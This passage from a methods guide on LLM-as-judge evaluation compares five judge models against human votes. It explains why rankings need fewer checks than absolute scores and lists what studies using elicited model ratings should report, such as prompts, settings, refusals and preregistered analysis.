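The last two columns of the table cover the 23 pairs of systems with a statistically clear winner among human voters. They show how often each judge also found a clear winner and how often it was the same as the human voters' winner.

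| Judge | τ with human ranking | Clear winner | Same winner as people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 14 | 7 |

Among the three low-cost judges (Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna), conclusions that two judges shared matched the human result 90% of the time on average, compared with 80% for single judges. The whole gain came from removing Luna's mistakes. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree did not improve accuracy, because both made the same single mistake. Requiring either of them to agree with Luna left a conclusion for only 8 of the 23 pairs, and 7 of those were right. Agreement between two judges is therefore weak evidence unless a researcher already knows that at least one is good at the task.

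More verdicts from the same judge often didn't help. With samples of up to 100 verdicts, Sonnet failed to reach the human result reliably on 6 of 23 pairs with a clear gap in the human votes, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16. For Haiku and Flash-Lite, 25 verdicts were enough on all but one pair.

Luna ran with reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor results. The voters' preferences also aren't a standard of correctness, so Opus and Sonnet may have had good reasons to disagree with them. Even so, a small set of human votes would help more in predicting what users prefer than thousands of extra verdicts from an untested judge. The whole judging exercise cost about $157, so the number of calls was not the limiting factor.

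### Which checks a claim needs

Some errors, such as a judge's general strictness, cancel out of a comparison but not out of an absolute figure.

In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026), seven models from different providers scored 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk. On average, 34.4% of the variation in scores came from differences between earnings calls that the models agreed on. Another 33.4% came from some models scoring higher than others overall, and the remaining 32.2% came from models scoring particular earnings calls differently, beyond these overall differences.

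Overall strictness doesn't affect a ranking, so for an average over M models:

Reliability of a ranking = 34.4 / (34.4 + 32.2 / M)

Reliability of a level = 34.4 / (34.4 + (33.4 + 32.2) / M)

| Models averaged | Ranking | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

This calculation is only a guide because it uses the average shares, and the measures differed widely. In the study, the seven-model average reached a reliability of 0.80 on 10 of the 13 measures for rankings, but on only 5 for levels. High reliability doesn't rule out an error that all the models share.

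| Claim | What cancels out | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| A ranking ("A is more toxic than B") | Shifts that affect every item equally | Several wordings and models, both orders, extra draws for close items |
| A difference ("A scores 0.05 higher") | The same shifts, if both items get the same prompts and models | The checks for a ranking, a second scale, and a margin of error that includes wording and model |
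| An absolute level ("the household should pay $1,200") | Nothing | All of the above, anchoring and scope tests, a second elicitation format, and outside evidence |

If a model overrates long texts and one group writes longer texts, the comparison will favour that group under every wording, so averaging across wordings won't remove the error. Comparing the model's ratings with expert labels for a sample of texts from both groups can reveal it.

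### What to report

A reader can judge an elicited number only if the report includes:

- *Prompts.* The exact text of every wording, including system instructions, examples and the order of the options.
- *Models.* The full identifier, provider, means of access and dates of the calls, since the same name can refer to different versions over time.
- *Settings.* Temperature, reasoning level and output limit, including any the researcher couldn't control. Three of Han and Kim's five judges did not accept a temperature setting, and their settings table states this.
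- *Answers.* The raw answers or their full distribution for each question, wording and order, not only the averages.
- *Missing answers.* The number of refusals, unreadable answers, ties and retries, and how the analysis treated them.
- *Checks.* The result of every check, including those that failed.
- *Analysis rules.* Every choice that could change the result. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), an audit of its own earlier results, four findings depended on undocumented choices, such as how long to wait before classing a slow model as unavailable.

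Ties need particular care. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that forced choices alone can't show how often a judge would have called a tie. A 60/40 split could come from a judge that would never call a tie, or from one that would choose A 30% of the time, B 20% and a tie 50%.

Researchers should also fix their predictions, prompts and analysis before collecting the main data, because otherwise they can easily try several prompts and keep the most convenient result. Messing cites a 2025 study by Baumann and others, who found that someone choosing models and prompts to get a convenient result could reverse the direction of 68% of statistically significant effects. Plans can still change for good reasons. Han and Kim dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of their results, and they report the change and when they made it, so readers can decide how much it matters.
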